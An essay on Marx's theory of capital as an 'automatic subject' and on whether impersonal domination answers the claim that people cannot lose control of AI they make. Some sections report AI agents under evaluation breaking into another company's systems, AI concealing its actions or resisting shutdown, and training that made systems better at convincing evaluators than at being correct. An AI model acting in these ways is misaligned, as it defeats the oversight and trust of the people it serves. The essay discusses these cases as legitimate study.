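# Capital as an "automatic subject": whether Marx's theory of impersonal domination supports fears of losing control of AI

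## The dispute and the terms it uses

Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and critic of economics, held that people in a capitalist economy are ruled by something they make themselves. He described capital as value that expands itself through a repeated cycle in which someone buys goods, sells them for more than they cost, and begins again. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he called value in this movement an "automatic subject", although it consists only of relations between people. Later readers, above all the historian Moishe Postone (1942–2018), developed this into a theory of domination that no person exercises.

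Marx's theory can support either side of the current disagreement about whether AI could come to rule people. Some critics use the theory to argue that AI cannot rule people, because people make it. But the theory also seems to offer a counterexample, because it holds that capital rules people even though they make it.

### The argument from social origin

The critics make an argument from social origin, reasoning from where AI comes from to what it cannot do. The argument has the following steps.

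1. People design, train, own and maintain AI systems, and people set the aims that the systems carry out.
2. A thing that people make and keep going in this way has no power of its own over them. Whatever power it seems to have is the power of some people over others.
3. To credit such a thing with power of its own is fetishism.
4. Anyone who fears losing control of AI credits AI with power of its own.
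5. So the fear is confused, and its proper object is the people and companies behind the machines.

Fetishism is Marx's word for the way social relations between producers take the form of properties and powers of things. A banknote seems to have the power to buy a dinner, but it would buy nothing if people stopped accepting it.

Critics seldom write out all five steps, and some might accept only a few. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) plainly states the first step, that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and that manufacturers and operators modify systems that fail to serve their purpose. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), Luccioni and LaCroix come close to the last two steps when they argue that talk of autonomous AI hides human decisions and feeds stories of a force beyond human control.

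In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), treated the breach as evidence about how people might lose control of AI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, replied that the Panel had presented corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery. Someone who agrees with the Panel will probably want better ways of training and monitoring agents, while someone who agrees with its critics will look first to the company's liability.

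Step 1 is mostly a plain fact, though the definition of misalignment below raises a doubt about the word "aims". The argument depends mainly on step 2, which is much less obvious than it sounds. A traffic jam consists of drivers and their cars and would not exist without the drivers, yet no driver in it can get home, and none of them ordered the others to stop. Human origin alone does not seem to settle whether people control something or are controlled by it.

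Marx made a similar but far larger claim. In the chapter of *Capital* on accumulation, he wrote that just as the products of man's own brain govern him in religion, man is "governed by the products of his own hand" in capitalist production. If he was right, step 2 is false as a general rule, because at least one thing made wholly of human activity rules the people whose activity it is. This report examines that reply.

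This reply is awkward for critics who take their idea of fetishism from Marx. In *The AI Fetish*, Levant (2025) describes AI as congealed human labour that people mistake for an autonomous force, but also says that commodities take on a spectral life that dominates their producers. Levant reconciles the two claims by attributing the domination to capital, not to the technology. That may well be right, but it still concedes that something people made can dominate them. Step 2 is therefore no longer enough on its own, and the critic also has to show what capital has that AI lacks.

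### Marx's vocabulary

The reply depends on a handful of terms, most of which Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, introduces in the opening chapter.

A commodity is a useful thing that someone produces in order to exchange it. The tomatoes a grower takes to market are commodities, but any kept for the grower's own soup are not. Producing something for other people is not enough to make it a commodity. Marx notes that the corn a medieval peasant grew for his lord and his parson did not become a commodity, because it changed hands without an exchange.

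Use-value is a thing's usefulness, which depends on its physical properties. An umbrella, for example, keeps off the rain. Exchange-value is the proportion in which a thing trades for others, such as one umbrella for four cups of coffee. This proportion looks accidental because it varies with time and place, but Marx thought it depended on something steadier. He reasoned that if a quantity of corn trades for a quantity of iron, the two must be equal in some third respect, just as a surveyor can compare fields of different shapes by dividing them into triangles. He ruled out physical properties such as weight and chemical composition because they matter only to a thing's usefulness, and people who exchange goods as equals set aside differences in usefulness. Marx concluded that the remaining common property is that both goods are products of labour.

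Marx uses "value" to mean the social worth that commodities share. A commodity's value depends on its socially necessary labour time, which is the time it takes to make with the average skill and technique of the day. A joiner who spends three days on a table that others finish in one has therefore not made a table with three times the value. Value is distinct from usefulness (air is useful but has no value) and from price, which fluctuates for many reasons.

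The reasoning has a gap, because goods that trade for one another have more in common than labour. People also want them, and their supply is limited. Most economists today use those facts to explain prices, without Marx's concept of value. This damages some parts of the theory of domination more than others, and some of it still holds on weaker assumptions, as the case of the hand-loom weavers will show.

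Abstract labour is work considered purely as the expenditure of human effort, whatever the task. When a plumber spends an afternoon's fee on an afternoon of piano lessons, the two afternoons of work count as amounts of the same thing, though the tasks have little in common. Marx thought that people equate their work by trading, without first having this idea of it: "We are not aware of this, nevertheless we do it."

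Surplus-value is the amount by which value grows when someone advances it as capital. In the fourth chapter of *Capital*, Marx gives the example of a merchant who buys cotton for £100 and resells it for £110; the extra £10 is surplus-value. This example does not explain the source of the £10, which Marx argues is unpaid labour. Suppose an assistant in a sandwich shop adds £200 of value in a day, beyond the cost of bread, rent and equipment, and earns £120. The owner keeps the remaining £80, and for Marx the prospect of that £80 is why the owner hires anyone.

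### Personal and impersonal domination

In personal domination, one person can command another, and both know it. A serf in medieval Europe knew whom he served and could tell the days he worked on the lord's land from the days he worked on his own. Marx says that such relations appear as what they are, personal relations between people, because labour and its products need not take a form that disguises them.

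In a footnote, Marx uses two French proverbs to contrast personal and impersonal power. *Nulle terre sans seigneur* (no land without its lord) describes the power conferred by landed property, which rests on personal relations of mastery and servitude. *L'argent n'a pas de maître* (money has no master) describes the impersonal power of money. Anyone with a hundred pounds, whatever their birth or rank, can command a hundred pounds' worth of other people's work, and loses that power when they spend the money.

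The footnote develops the idea only partly, because it concerns the power that money gives to the person who has it. The reply to the argument from social origin needs a pressure that acts on people without anyone exercising it. Marx gives an example in his discussion of labour time. He estimates that when power-looms came into use in England, they halved the labour needed to turn a given quantity of yarn into cloth. The hand-loom weavers worked as long and as well as before, but an hour of their weaving now counted for half an hour, and their cloth lost half its value.

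Nobody had given the weavers an order, and they had no lord to petition. The example does not depend on Marx's theory of value, because an economist who thinks labour time has nothing to do with value would also expect a cheaper method to lower the price of cloth and the weavers' income. Marx generalises the point in the same chapter. He writes that producers encounter their collective activity as a movement of things, and that these things "rule the producers instead of being ruled by them".

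Impersonal domination is subjection to pressures that arise from how people's actions fit together, not from any person's command. A drought can also ruin people without anyone ordering it, but it needs no human participation, whereas the pressure on the weavers consisted entirely of other people buying looms, selling cloth and choosing the cheaper bolt. Because people could in principle arrange those things otherwise, Marx treats the result as a form of rule rather than a misfortune. One of the main points in dispute is whether "rule" is the right word for it or only a strong metaphor.

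Particular people can still gain under impersonal domination, as mill owners did from the looms. Wage workers can leave any particular employer, but they usually cannot do without one altogether. Marx thought that the variety of employers only concealed this dependence on capital as a whole. So unless all power has to belong to someone, critics of AI companies can be right that identifiable people profit and bear responsibility, while everyone, including those people, is also under impersonal pressure.

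### What losing control of AI means

Step 4 of the argument is a claim about what people fear, which they have defined with some care. The fullest recent statement is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, published in February 2026. It defines loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave a less strict definition in September, under which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, with no condition about how hard it would be to regain control.

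Misalignment is a possible cause of losing control, not the loss itself. A system is misaligned if its behaviour tends to conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

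The coin experiment raises the doubt about step 1. People had arranged everything about the experiment, and in that sense the agent's aim came from outside the agent, but nobody had intended the aim it ended up with. "People set the aims" is true in the sense that people carry out the training, but not in the sense that they get the aims they had in mind.

These definitions also do not require a machine to have a mind. *AI Narrative Breakdown* denies that AI systems have agency in any meaningful sense, arguing that agency involves having one's own intentions and a moment of conscious decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines even a capability such as deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without reference to consciousness. Someone could therefore accept the first work's account of agency and still worry about everything the second describes.

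The safety literature also divides loss of control into active and passive. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, for instance by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. Misalignment is the usual explanation, though a person could also build or instruct a system to behave this way. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so broadly that they stop exercising control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes how people delegate important decisions because competitors do so or because they trust the systems, and how the decisions then grow too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. For example, a bank's staff might approve every loan a model recommends because they cannot check thousands a day and rival banks do not check either. The model may be doing exactly what the bank asked. *Reframing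 AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes more generally that writers often tie loss of control closely to misalignment, although people can lose control in many other ways.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* deals with active loss of control in its section on the subject. In February, it reported that AI systems had shown the relevant capabilities only in rudimentary form, in laboratory settings. By September, the UN Panel was writing about a real breach outside the laboratory, which involved a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat its uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

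### Three questions to keep apart

Refuting an argument against a fear does not support the fear. If someone says that a bridge must be safe because a famous engineer designed it, pointing to famous engineers whose bridges fell down refutes the argument but does not show that this bridge is unsafe. The reply from Marx has the same limit. If people really are subject to something that consists of their own activity, then human origin does not guarantee human control, and step 2 of the argument from social origin fails. This does not establish whether any AI system will escape human control.

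Support for the fear of losing control of AI has to come from what AI systems do in tests and in use, and from how firms and governments deploy them. The history of capital might count as evidence about deployment if the mechanism that binds people to the market also affects the people who build and buy AI. That would have to be shown for AI, and a similarity between descriptions of capital and AI would not be enough to show it.

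The answer also depends on the kind of loss of control. A mechanism that leads competing firms to hand over decisions to AI could make passive loss of control more likely. The weavers similarly lost their living without anyone planning it and without the looms resisting anyone. But the same mechanism could have no bearing on whether a single AI system deceives its operators.

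## How value comes to move and grow by itself in Marx's Capital

Marx introduces the phrase "automatic subject" in chapter 4 of the first volume of *Capital*, where he asks why some money is capital and other money is just money. The coins are the same, but Marx distinguishes capital from other money by the order in which people buy and sell.

### Selling in order to buy, and buying in order to sell

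A farmer sells some corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C–M–C, because a commodity is exchanged for money and the money for another commodity. The cotton merchant in the earlier example, who turns £100 into £110, buys first and then sells, which Marx writes as M–C–M. Each sequence consists of one sale and one purchase and involves three people. One only sells, one only buys, and one does both.

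The farmer's £3 now belongs to the clothes dealer, and the clothes leave the market because the farmer wears them. The farmer could sell more corn for more money, but that would be a new transaction, not the return of the first £3. The merchant, by contrast, parts with the £100 only to get it back, so Marx says the merchant advances the money rather than spending it. This holds even if the merchant has to sell the cotton for £50 and loses half the money, because the merchant still bought in order to sell.

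The farmer's exchange makes sense even if the corn and the clothes have the same value, because they meet different needs. Buying cotton for £100 and selling it for £100 would be absurd, since keeping the money would give the same result with less risk. Two sums of money differ only in size, so the merchant's sequence makes sense only if the second sum is larger. Marx therefore writes its full form as M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM and ΔM is the surplus-value.

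Marx calls the process in which a sum of value is advanced and returns larger *Verwertung*. Recent translators render this as "valorisation", while the 1887 English translation describes value as expanding itself. Socialist Standard (2024), the magazine of the Socialist Party of Great Britain, argues for the older wording on the grounds that "valorization" obscures the exploitation of workers.

Only the merchant sees the whole sequence. Marx makes this point in chapter 5, and *Marx, à mesure* (2024), an annotated Belgian anthology from the Association Culturelle Joseph Jacquemotte, reprints the chapter in French. The person who sold the cotton to the merchant and the person who later bought it each made an ordinary trade, and neither cares about the other. A single purchase therefore does not show whether the money is capital, because that depends on what the buyer does next.

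### Why £110 has the same reason to grow as £100

The farmer's needs limit selling in order to buy, since a household can use only so many coats. Marx credits Aristotle with distinguishing household management, in which people seek useful things and at some point have enough, from moneymaking, in which exchange begins and ends with money and wealth has no limit.

Suppose the merchant now has £110. It remains capital only if the merchant advances it again, since money spent on furniture stops being capital and money locked away does not grow. The merchant has as much reason to advance it as the first time, because £110, like £100, is a limited sum, and someone who wanted more than £100 has the same reason to want more than £110. The extra £10 joins the original £100 in a single sum, ready for the next purchase. At the same rate of gain, the second round yields £121 and the tenth about £259.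 Because the same reason to continue applies after every round, Marx concludes that the circulation of capital has no limits.

Marx's argument in Chapter 4 is conditional. It shows that if someone aims to expand value, that aim has no built-in stopping point, but it does not show that anyone must keep pursuing it. The merchant could take the £110 and retire, as some merchants do. To show that owners in general cannot stop, Marx needs the pressure of competition, which he introduces only later in the book. Chapter 4 is therefore not yet a full counterexample to the claim that people's own products cannot rule them.

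### The capitalist as personification

Marx next considers the owner of the money, who carries out this movement. The money leaves the owner's pocket and returns to it. Buying in order to sell has the objective result of increasing value, and the owner adopts that result as a personal aim. To that extent the owner is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". A personification, in this sense, is a person acting as the bearer of an economic role.

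Marx's phrase "to that extent" means that an owner functions as a capitalist only in so far as the pursuit of more and more wealth is the sole motive for what the owner does. A woman who closes an unprofitable bakery and later buys her daughter a cake acts as capital personified only when she closes the bakery. Marx is describing the role, and the people who fill it may be generous or mean. He calls the capitalist a "rational miser". Both the miser and the capitalist want wealth without end, but the miser tries to get it by keeping money out of trade, while the capitalist gets it by putting the money back in. The capitalist aims at neither the usefulness of the goods nor the profit on any one deal, and so may accept a loss on one shipment to keep a customer who will bring profit for years.

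Translators disagree about how much choice the owner has. Marx calls the owner the *bewußter Träger*, or conscious bearer, of the movement. In Paul Reitter's 2024 translation, the owner becomes a capitalist "when he acts as" this bearer. Meade McCloughan, reviewing the translation in Portside's *Karl Marx Capital*, objects that the added words suggest a choice that Marx does not mention. In Ben Fowkes's 1976 translation, the possessor of money simply becomes a capitalist "as the conscious bearer of this movement". McCloughan is right about the German, but it describes what owners are while they are in the role and does not settle whether they can leave it.

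In Marx's account, only people, not value, have consciousness and will. He can therefore accept the first step of the critics' argument, that people set the aims, and still ask why so many owners set the same one. His answer is that anyone who acts as a capitalist has to aim at the growth of value, because that aim defines the role.

### Where the increase comes from

Marx's tone changes when he writes that value, because it is value, "has acquired the occult quality of being able to add value to itself". It has young, or at least "lays golden eggs". Scholastic philosophers used occult qualities, or hidden powers, to explain what things do. Molière mocked such explanations with a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Saying that value grows because it is value explains just as little, and Marx must have expected readers to notice. He closes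 the chapter by calling M–C–M′ the general formula of capital "as it appears prima facie within the sphere of circulation", that is, as it looks to someone who watches only the buying and selling.

In chapter 5, Marx explains why buying and selling cannot be the source of this growth. If the merchant gets £110 for cotton worth £100, the buyer is £10 worse off, and the two together have no more than before. If all sellers raise their prices by a tenth, each loses as a buyer what they gained as a seller. Marx concludes that the money's owner must find a commodity on the market whose use creates more value than the commodity costs. In chapter 6, he identifies this commodity as labour-power, a person's capacity to work, which the worker sells for a limited time.

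In chapter 7 (chapter 5 in the German editions), Marx works this out for a spinning mill. He assumes that twelve hours of labour add 6 shillings of value. He also assumes that the food, fuel and other things a spinner needs for a day take six hours to produce, so a day's labour-power costs 3 shillings. In six hours the spinner turns 10 lbs of cotton into yarn.

| | Spinner works 6 hours | Spinner works 12 hours |
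|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 10s. (10 lbs) | 20s. (20 lbs) |
| Wear of the spindles | 2s. | 4s. |
| One day's labour-power | 3s. | 3s. |
| Total advanced | 15s. | 27s. |
| Value of the yarn | 15s. | 30s. |
| Surplus-value | none | 3s. |

After six hours, the yarn is worth only what the owner spent to make it. Over twelve hours, the mill uses twice as much cotton and wears out its spindles twice as much, but the labour-power costs no more because the owner has already paid for the day. The cotton and spindles transfer 24 shillings of value to the yarn. The spinner adds another 6 shillings but is paid only 3. The owner has therefore spent 27 shillings on yarn worth 30, an increase of one-ninth, even though everything was bought and sold at its full value.

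Marx has the mill owner object that he gave up pleasures the money could have bought, and that he also did some work in supervising the spinner. Marx answers mostly with sarcasm, but economists have developed both objections into serious theories in which profit rewards waiting, risk or organisation. The yarn example does not refute these theories, because it assumes that only labour adds value, which leaves no other possible source for the 3 shillings. The account of M–C–M′ does not depend on that assumption, since an owner can advance £100, take in £110 and begin again whatever explains the profit.

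In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx writes that value preserves itself through circulation and "increases itself through exchange with living labour". If he is right that the growth comes from labour, value does not literally expand itself. Hans-Georg Bensch adds, in *Zum „Automatischen Subjekt“*, that serfs and slaves also worked beyond their own upkeep, and their lords consumed the surplus as luxuries. Under capital, Bensch argues, the surplus instead takes the form of better and better means of production, such as semiconductor production lines, which nobody can personally consume and which are useful only for producing more.

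Bensch takes this too far when he treats consumption as almost irrelevant, since a semiconductor plant would soon close if its chips went into products nobody wanted. But the example does help show how growth could become an end in itself, because a firm can always put last year's profit into a larger plant, while a lord's appetite for banquets has some limit.

### The wording of "automatic subject"

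Marx writes that value passes from one form to the other without losing itself and so becomes "ein automatisches Subjekt" (an automatic subject). Shortly afterwards he calls value the *Subjekt* of a process, and then its *übergreifendes Subjekt*, a subject that reaches over and takes in everything the process involves. These phrases were evidently difficult even for Germans. A 1928 Berlin printing, *Der Produktionsprozeß des Kapitals*, added explanations in brackets, describing the automatic subject as "a being with its own motion" and the subject of the process as "the bearer".

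The first authorised English translation, by Samuel Moore and Edward Aveling, does not use the word "subject" in these sentences. In that version, which Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels edited in 1887, value "assumes an automatically active character" and is "the active factor in a process". This wording is clear and keeps the idea of activity, but it hides the fact that Marx was using a philosophical term. Fowkes restored the term in 1976 with "automatic subject" and "the subject of a process". Wolfgang Fritz Haug complains in *On the Need for a New English Translation of Marx's Capital* that Fowkes relied heavily on the 1887 version and took over some of its shifts of meaning, but in this passage, at least, Fowkes went back to the German. Reitter stays close to the German in a related phrase, writing "self-valorizing value" where the 1887 version has "self-expanding value".

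The French edition, which Joseph Roy translated and Marx revised between 1872 and 1875, omits the clause in which value turns into an automatic subject. Value instead presents itself as "une substance automatique, douée d'une vie propre", an automatic substance with a life of its own. In the German, value has acquired the occult quality of adding to itself, but in the French it only seems (*semble*) to have acquired it.

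The evidence that Marx had come to think the German misleading is thin. Peter E. Gordon recounts in the *London Review of Books* that Marx told his Russian translator he had needed to "smooth out" the French version, and Marxists still argue over whether the result improves on the German or merely simplifies it. In *The Regime of Capital*, an interview with Endter and Knatz (2024), Reitter says that for some important passages nobody can tell whether the wording is Marx's or Roy's, because the manuscript that Marx revised is not available. Engels kept the phrase "automatic subject" in the German editions he prepared after Marx's death.

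The French version also keeps much of the idea even though it drops the word "subject", since an automatic substance with its own life is at least as bold a notion as an automatic subject. The change from "has" to "seems" matters more, because it makes explicit what the joke about golden eggs implies, that value's power to grow out of itself is not what it appears to be.

"Automatic" is misleading for a different reason. The word now suggests a mechanism that only responds, like a door that opens when someone walks up to it. Micaloni (2018), in *Dall'anima semovente al 'soggetto automatico'*, shows that an automaton could also mean something that contains the source of its own movement. Marx used the word this way in the *Grundrisse* (reproduced in MR Online 2019), where he describes a system of machinery driven by an automaton, "a moving power that moves itself", with the workers as merely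 its "conscious linkages". The workers supply the consciousness that the machinery lacks, much as the owner supplies it for the movement of value in chapter 4 of *Capital*.

### Substance and subject in Hegel

Bensch maintains that Marx chose the words "substance" and "subject" deliberately, and not as metaphors or in irony. They come from a long philosophical tradition, and Marx knew them above all from G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831). In the preface to the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel wrote that we must grasp the true not only as substance but equally as subject.

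In the older philosophical sense, a substance is whatever stays the same while its properties change, as a leaf does when it turns from green to brown. Spinoza added that a substance in the full sense is the cause of itself and depends on nothing else. Bensch finds both features in capital. Value remains while its form changes from money to cotton and back to money. It also produces its own starting point, because the capital that an owner advances this year consists of surplus-value from earlier years. Marx himself calls value a self-moving substance, on the page after he calls it an automatic subject.

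Hegel uses "subject" to mean an activity that keeps itself going by turning into something other than itself, not only a person with thoughts. Bensch compares this to bare life, in which an animal stays alive by seizing and consuming things that are not part of it. Hegel also describes the subject as a circle that begins from its end and has that end as its purpose. M–C–M′ fits this description closely, since it starts with money, has money as its purpose, and passes through cotton, spindles and a day's spinning. For Bensch, those useful things and activities are the "other" that capital consumes to preserve itself.

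Bensch draws a second point from grammar. The subject of a sentence is what the sentence is about, and the first sentence of *Capital* is about wealth in societies where capitalist production prevails. At that stage wealth is only Marx's topic, and Marx makes the judgements about it. Bensch argues that, as the book proceeds, wealth in this form turns out to determine what people do and even how they think. A chapter on buying and selling cannot establish such a large claim, but the claim does explain why Marx would want the word "subject", which can mean both what people talk about and something that acts.

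The most obvious difficulty for Bensch is that the passage is funny, and a reader could take the whole page for a parody of philosophers who attribute people's actions to concepts. Just after calling value a self-moving substance, Marx says that it enters into private relations with itself. He has value distinguish its original £100 from the added £10 as God the Father distinguishes himself from God the Son, though both are the same age, and then the two become one again, as £110. In an 1873 afterword, Marx also admitted that he had "coquetted" with Hegel's way of speaking here and there in the chapter on value.

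Marx argued for the shape of the movement in plain terms, with a farmer, a merchant and some cotton, before he used Hegel's language, and he never retracts that argument. He mocks only the idea that the movement explains its own growth, and three chapters later he explains the growth by the spinner's six unpaid hours instead. Bensch can therefore be right that "subject" is a serious description of how capital moves, even if the golden eggs are a joke. Whether Marx also thought the whole phrase "automatic subject" described capital adequately is still disputed. Behre and Rakowitz deny that he did, and Sommer and Wolf argue against them in *Kapital kao "automatski subjekt" i jedinstvo prikaza i kritike*.

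## How competition compels owners and workers alike

Later in *Capital*, Marx explains why owners and workers cannot simply stop, a question that chapter 4 leaves open. He argues that people who own no land, tools or savings have to sell their labour to live, and that owners have to keep up with their rivals to stay in business.

### Why people sell their labour

English governments once used open force to make people work for wages. Landowners had driven many peasants off the land, and the new workshops could not employ them as fast as they arrived. Many became beggars and vagrants, and Marx lists the laws against them. Under a statute of 1547, anyone who refused to work became the slave of the person who had reported them. Once capitalist production was fully developed, Marx writes, "the dull compulsion of economic relations" completed the worker's subjection, and direct force became rare.

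"Dull" translates the German *stumm*, which means "mute". The philosopher Søren Mau prefers the literal translation and used it in the title of his book *Mute Compulsion* (2023). His article *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations* (2021), drawn from the same work, argues that most explanations of how capitalism survives recognise only two kinds of power, violence and ideology. Violence works through people's fear of pain and death, and ideology works through their beliefs, such as the belief that present arrangements are natural or fair. Mau adds economic power, which works by changing the material conditions people need to live.

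Suppose a landowner fences off the common land where a family keeps its cow. The eldest daughter goes to work in the cotton mill because the family no longer has any milk to drink or sell, though nobody orders her to go or persuades her that mill work is good for her. A person still has to pay the rent even if she rejects every justification of wage labour and never meets a policeman.

The daughter's position also depends on what her relatives and neighbours own. If her uncle still had a farm that could feed two households, she could leave the mill. Mau therefore argues that mute compulsion works only if nearly everyone outside the owning class lacks an independent living, including people who cook and care for children at home and live on someone else's wage. He defines class by access to the means of production rather than by employment.

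This dependence can deepen with time. A tailor who once made whole coats may spend ten years in a workshop sewing only buttonholes, a skill of little use anywhere else. Unemployment adds to the pressure. In 1848 the factory inspector Leonard Horner and his assistants questioned 10,270 men in 181 factories in his Lancashire district, and about 70 per cent of the workers examined favoured a ten-hour day. Most of those working longer hours said that they would rather work ten hours for less pay, but that others would immediately take their places if they refused. Marx reports this as evidence against the mill owners, who had claimed that the men wanted the long hours. It also supports Mau, because the men had not come to believe that long hours were good for them. Their employers had the personal power to dismiss them, but the threat worked because so many people outside the mill needed a job.

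Mute compulsion relies on the threat of violence, but it is more than indirect violence. The daughter cannot take the cow back to the common because the landowner would call the constable. Mau accepts that property needs a state with the power to enforce it, and Westgard Cruice (2023), reviewing the book, notes that he treats economic power as intertwined with violence and ideology. But the constable only keeps people off the land. He does not send anyone to the mill, so the threat of force alone does not explain why people go to work there every morning.

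*Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* raises a different objection, which is that it seems implausible to call someone with several job offers, a decent wage and reasonable conditions a "wage slave". This is a fair point about the degree of compulsion, but most people with good job offers still have to accept one of them. The longer someone can live without a wage, the weaker the compulsion. Savings and unemployment benefit let people turn down bad jobs, much as keeping a cow on the common once did.

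### Why owners keep up with one another

Mau argues that capital's economic power also extends to capitalists, as the headline of his interview *Capitalism Makes Everyone Bend to Its Will, Rich and Poor Alike* (2023) suggests. This is harder to believe than its power over workers, since owners have the means that workers lack. An example with two firms shows how it could happen.

Two firms make the same kettle for £10 and sell it for £11. The first owner spends the profit on a better machine, which cuts the cost of a kettle to £9. The second owner is happy with the business as it is and spends the profit on a boat. The first firm could go on charging £11, but its new machine makes more kettles than its present customers buy. To sell the rest, the owner lowers the price to £9.90, which still gives a profit of 10 per cent on cost.

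| | First firm's cost | Second firm's cost | Price | First firm's profit per kettle | Second firm's profit per kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £10 | £10 | £11 | £1 | £1 |
| First firm has the machine | £9 | £10 | £11 | £2 | £1 |
| Price falls | £9 | £10 | £9.90 | 90p | loss of 10p |
| Both firms have the machine | £9 | £9 | £9.90 | 90p | 90p |

The second owner has changed nothing, but the firm now loses 10 pence on every kettle it sells at the new price. If the owner charges £11, the customers leave. The owner can borrow money for the same machine, sell the firm or close it, but cannot go on as before. If both firms have the machine, each earns slightly less per kettle than it did at the start, and either can begin the process again. Moishe Postone later compared this pattern to a treadmill.

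Marx gives a similar example in chapter 12. Workers make twelve articles a day, each worth a shilling, or twelve pence. One capitalist finds a way to make twenty-four in the same time, which lowers the value of each to ninepence. He needs a larger market to sell them all, so he charges tenpence, which undercuts his rivals and still earns him an extra penny on each article. His surplus-value rises from one shilling a day to three. This advantage lasts only until his rivals adopt the new method, as the "coercive law of competition" forces them to. Marx states this in terms of labour time, but the kettle example, like the case of the weavers, can be stated in costs and prices alone.

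The example also explains most of what chapter 4 left unexplained. An owner can still retire, but whoever buys the firm will face the same price of £9.90. The pressure therefore falls on anyone who runs the business, and Marx says the individual capitalist experiences it as his own motive. Workers have fewer alternatives. The second owner can sell the firm and live on the proceeds for a while, or look for a job, whereas a worker who stops looking for a job may have nothing else to sell.

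Competitive pressure is not always this strong. A patent or a loyal clientele can protect a firm with high costs for years. With only two firms in the market, the owners could also agree to keep the price at £11 and not install the machine. If such agreements were easy to make and keep, the coercive laws of competition would not bind owners for long.

### The potters' petition

In early 1863, twenty-six firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including the famous Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law to limit children's working hours. Marx found their petition in the report of an official commission and quoted it in a footnote to chapter 10. The owners said they deplored the evils of child labour but that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement". A pottery that sent its children home early would have had to pay more than its neighbours to make the same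 plates.

Marx uses the petition to support his view that the treatment of workers does not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist. The petition is imperfect evidence, because it suited the potters to blame competition for conditions in their own workshops, and large firms may also have expected a law to hurt their smaller rivals more. Still, an owner who only wanted an excuse did not need to ask Parliament for a restriction, and this one would have deprived the petitioners of cheap labour.

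The same footnote gives a second case, which doesn't depend on taking employers at their word. When the price of cotton rose, manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to run their mills for shorter hours for a fixed period ending in about November 1871. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the reduced output to expand their business at the expense of the small firms. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for it. The voluntary agreement had worked so badly for them that they were willing to fund a campaign to restrict their own freedom to set hours.

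Economists would now call this a collective action problem. Every firm might prefer that all firms work shorter hours, but each gains by working longer while the others hold back. AI developers who say they would slow down if their rivals did too are describing their situation much as the potters described theirs.

### What the Factory Acts changed

The potters got their law after the commission reported. By then Parliament had been regulating textile mills for decades. Law could restrain the owners, but they made it hard to do so. The earliest Acts had no effect, because Parliament voted no money to enforce them. The Act of 1833 limited children under 13 to eight hours a day and those from 13 to 18 to twelve. But the legal factory day lasted fifteen hours, and owners moved children in and out of the mill throughout the day so that inspectors could not tell how long any child had worked.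 An Act of 1844 counted the hours of all children and young people from the moment the first of them started in the morning, and required mills to set their clocks by a public clock, such as the one at the nearest railway station.

When a ten-hour limit for women and young people took effect in 1848, many owners openly went back to the old shifts. In Stockport, a cotton-spinner named Eskrigge proposed such a scheme to the local inspector, who refused it. A few months later another spinner, Robinson, came before the magistrates for using an identical one. Three of the four magistrates were cotton-spinners, including Eskrigge, who acquitted Robinson and then introduced the scheme in his own mill. In February 1850 one of the highest courts in England ruled that the 1844 Act's ban on these shifts was meaningless as worded.

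Workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire held threatening meetings. Some owners also complained, because mills in large towns could evade the law while country mills could not find enough people to work in shifts. Owners who obeyed the 1833 Act had earlier protested to Parliament about competition from those who broke it. In August 1850 Parliament passed a compromise under which women and young people worked ten and a half hours on weekdays, between six in the morning and six in the evening. Parliament closed the remaining loophole for children in 1853.

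Marx calls the growth of the regulated industries between 1853 and 1860 wonderful, and says that their workers' health improved with it. Mill owners had warned that shift work was the only way to preserve Britain's industrial supremacy under a ten-hour limit. In 1855, an inspector reported that Prussian factory workers worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones, yet English cotton prospered. The English industry's lead in machinery may have protected it, and a trade without such a lead might have suffered more from a law that did not bind its foreign rivals.

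The kettle example helps explain why the law succeeded where agreements failed. A firm that shortened its hours alone raised only its own costs, whereas an Act that inspectors could enforce raised costs for every firm in the country at once. Firms still competed after the Act fixed the length of the day, because owners could cut costs with better machines and their rivals had to follow.

The Factory Acts offer evidence for both sides of the argument from social origin. They clearly succeeded in shortening the working day, which supports critics who say that people can control what they make. But this took inspectors, public money and a mass movement of workers, and half a century passed between the first Act and the one that closed the last gap. The fact that capital consists of human activity was not enough by itself to bring this about.

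### Whether a market can dominate anyone

Marx and his followers describe the way competition compels people as domination, a term that is normally an accusation. The philosopher Philip Pettit is the leading figure in a revival of republicanism, the tradition that understands freedom as having no master. On his view, a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett hold that only agents, meaning individuals or groups organised well enough to act together, can have such power over others.

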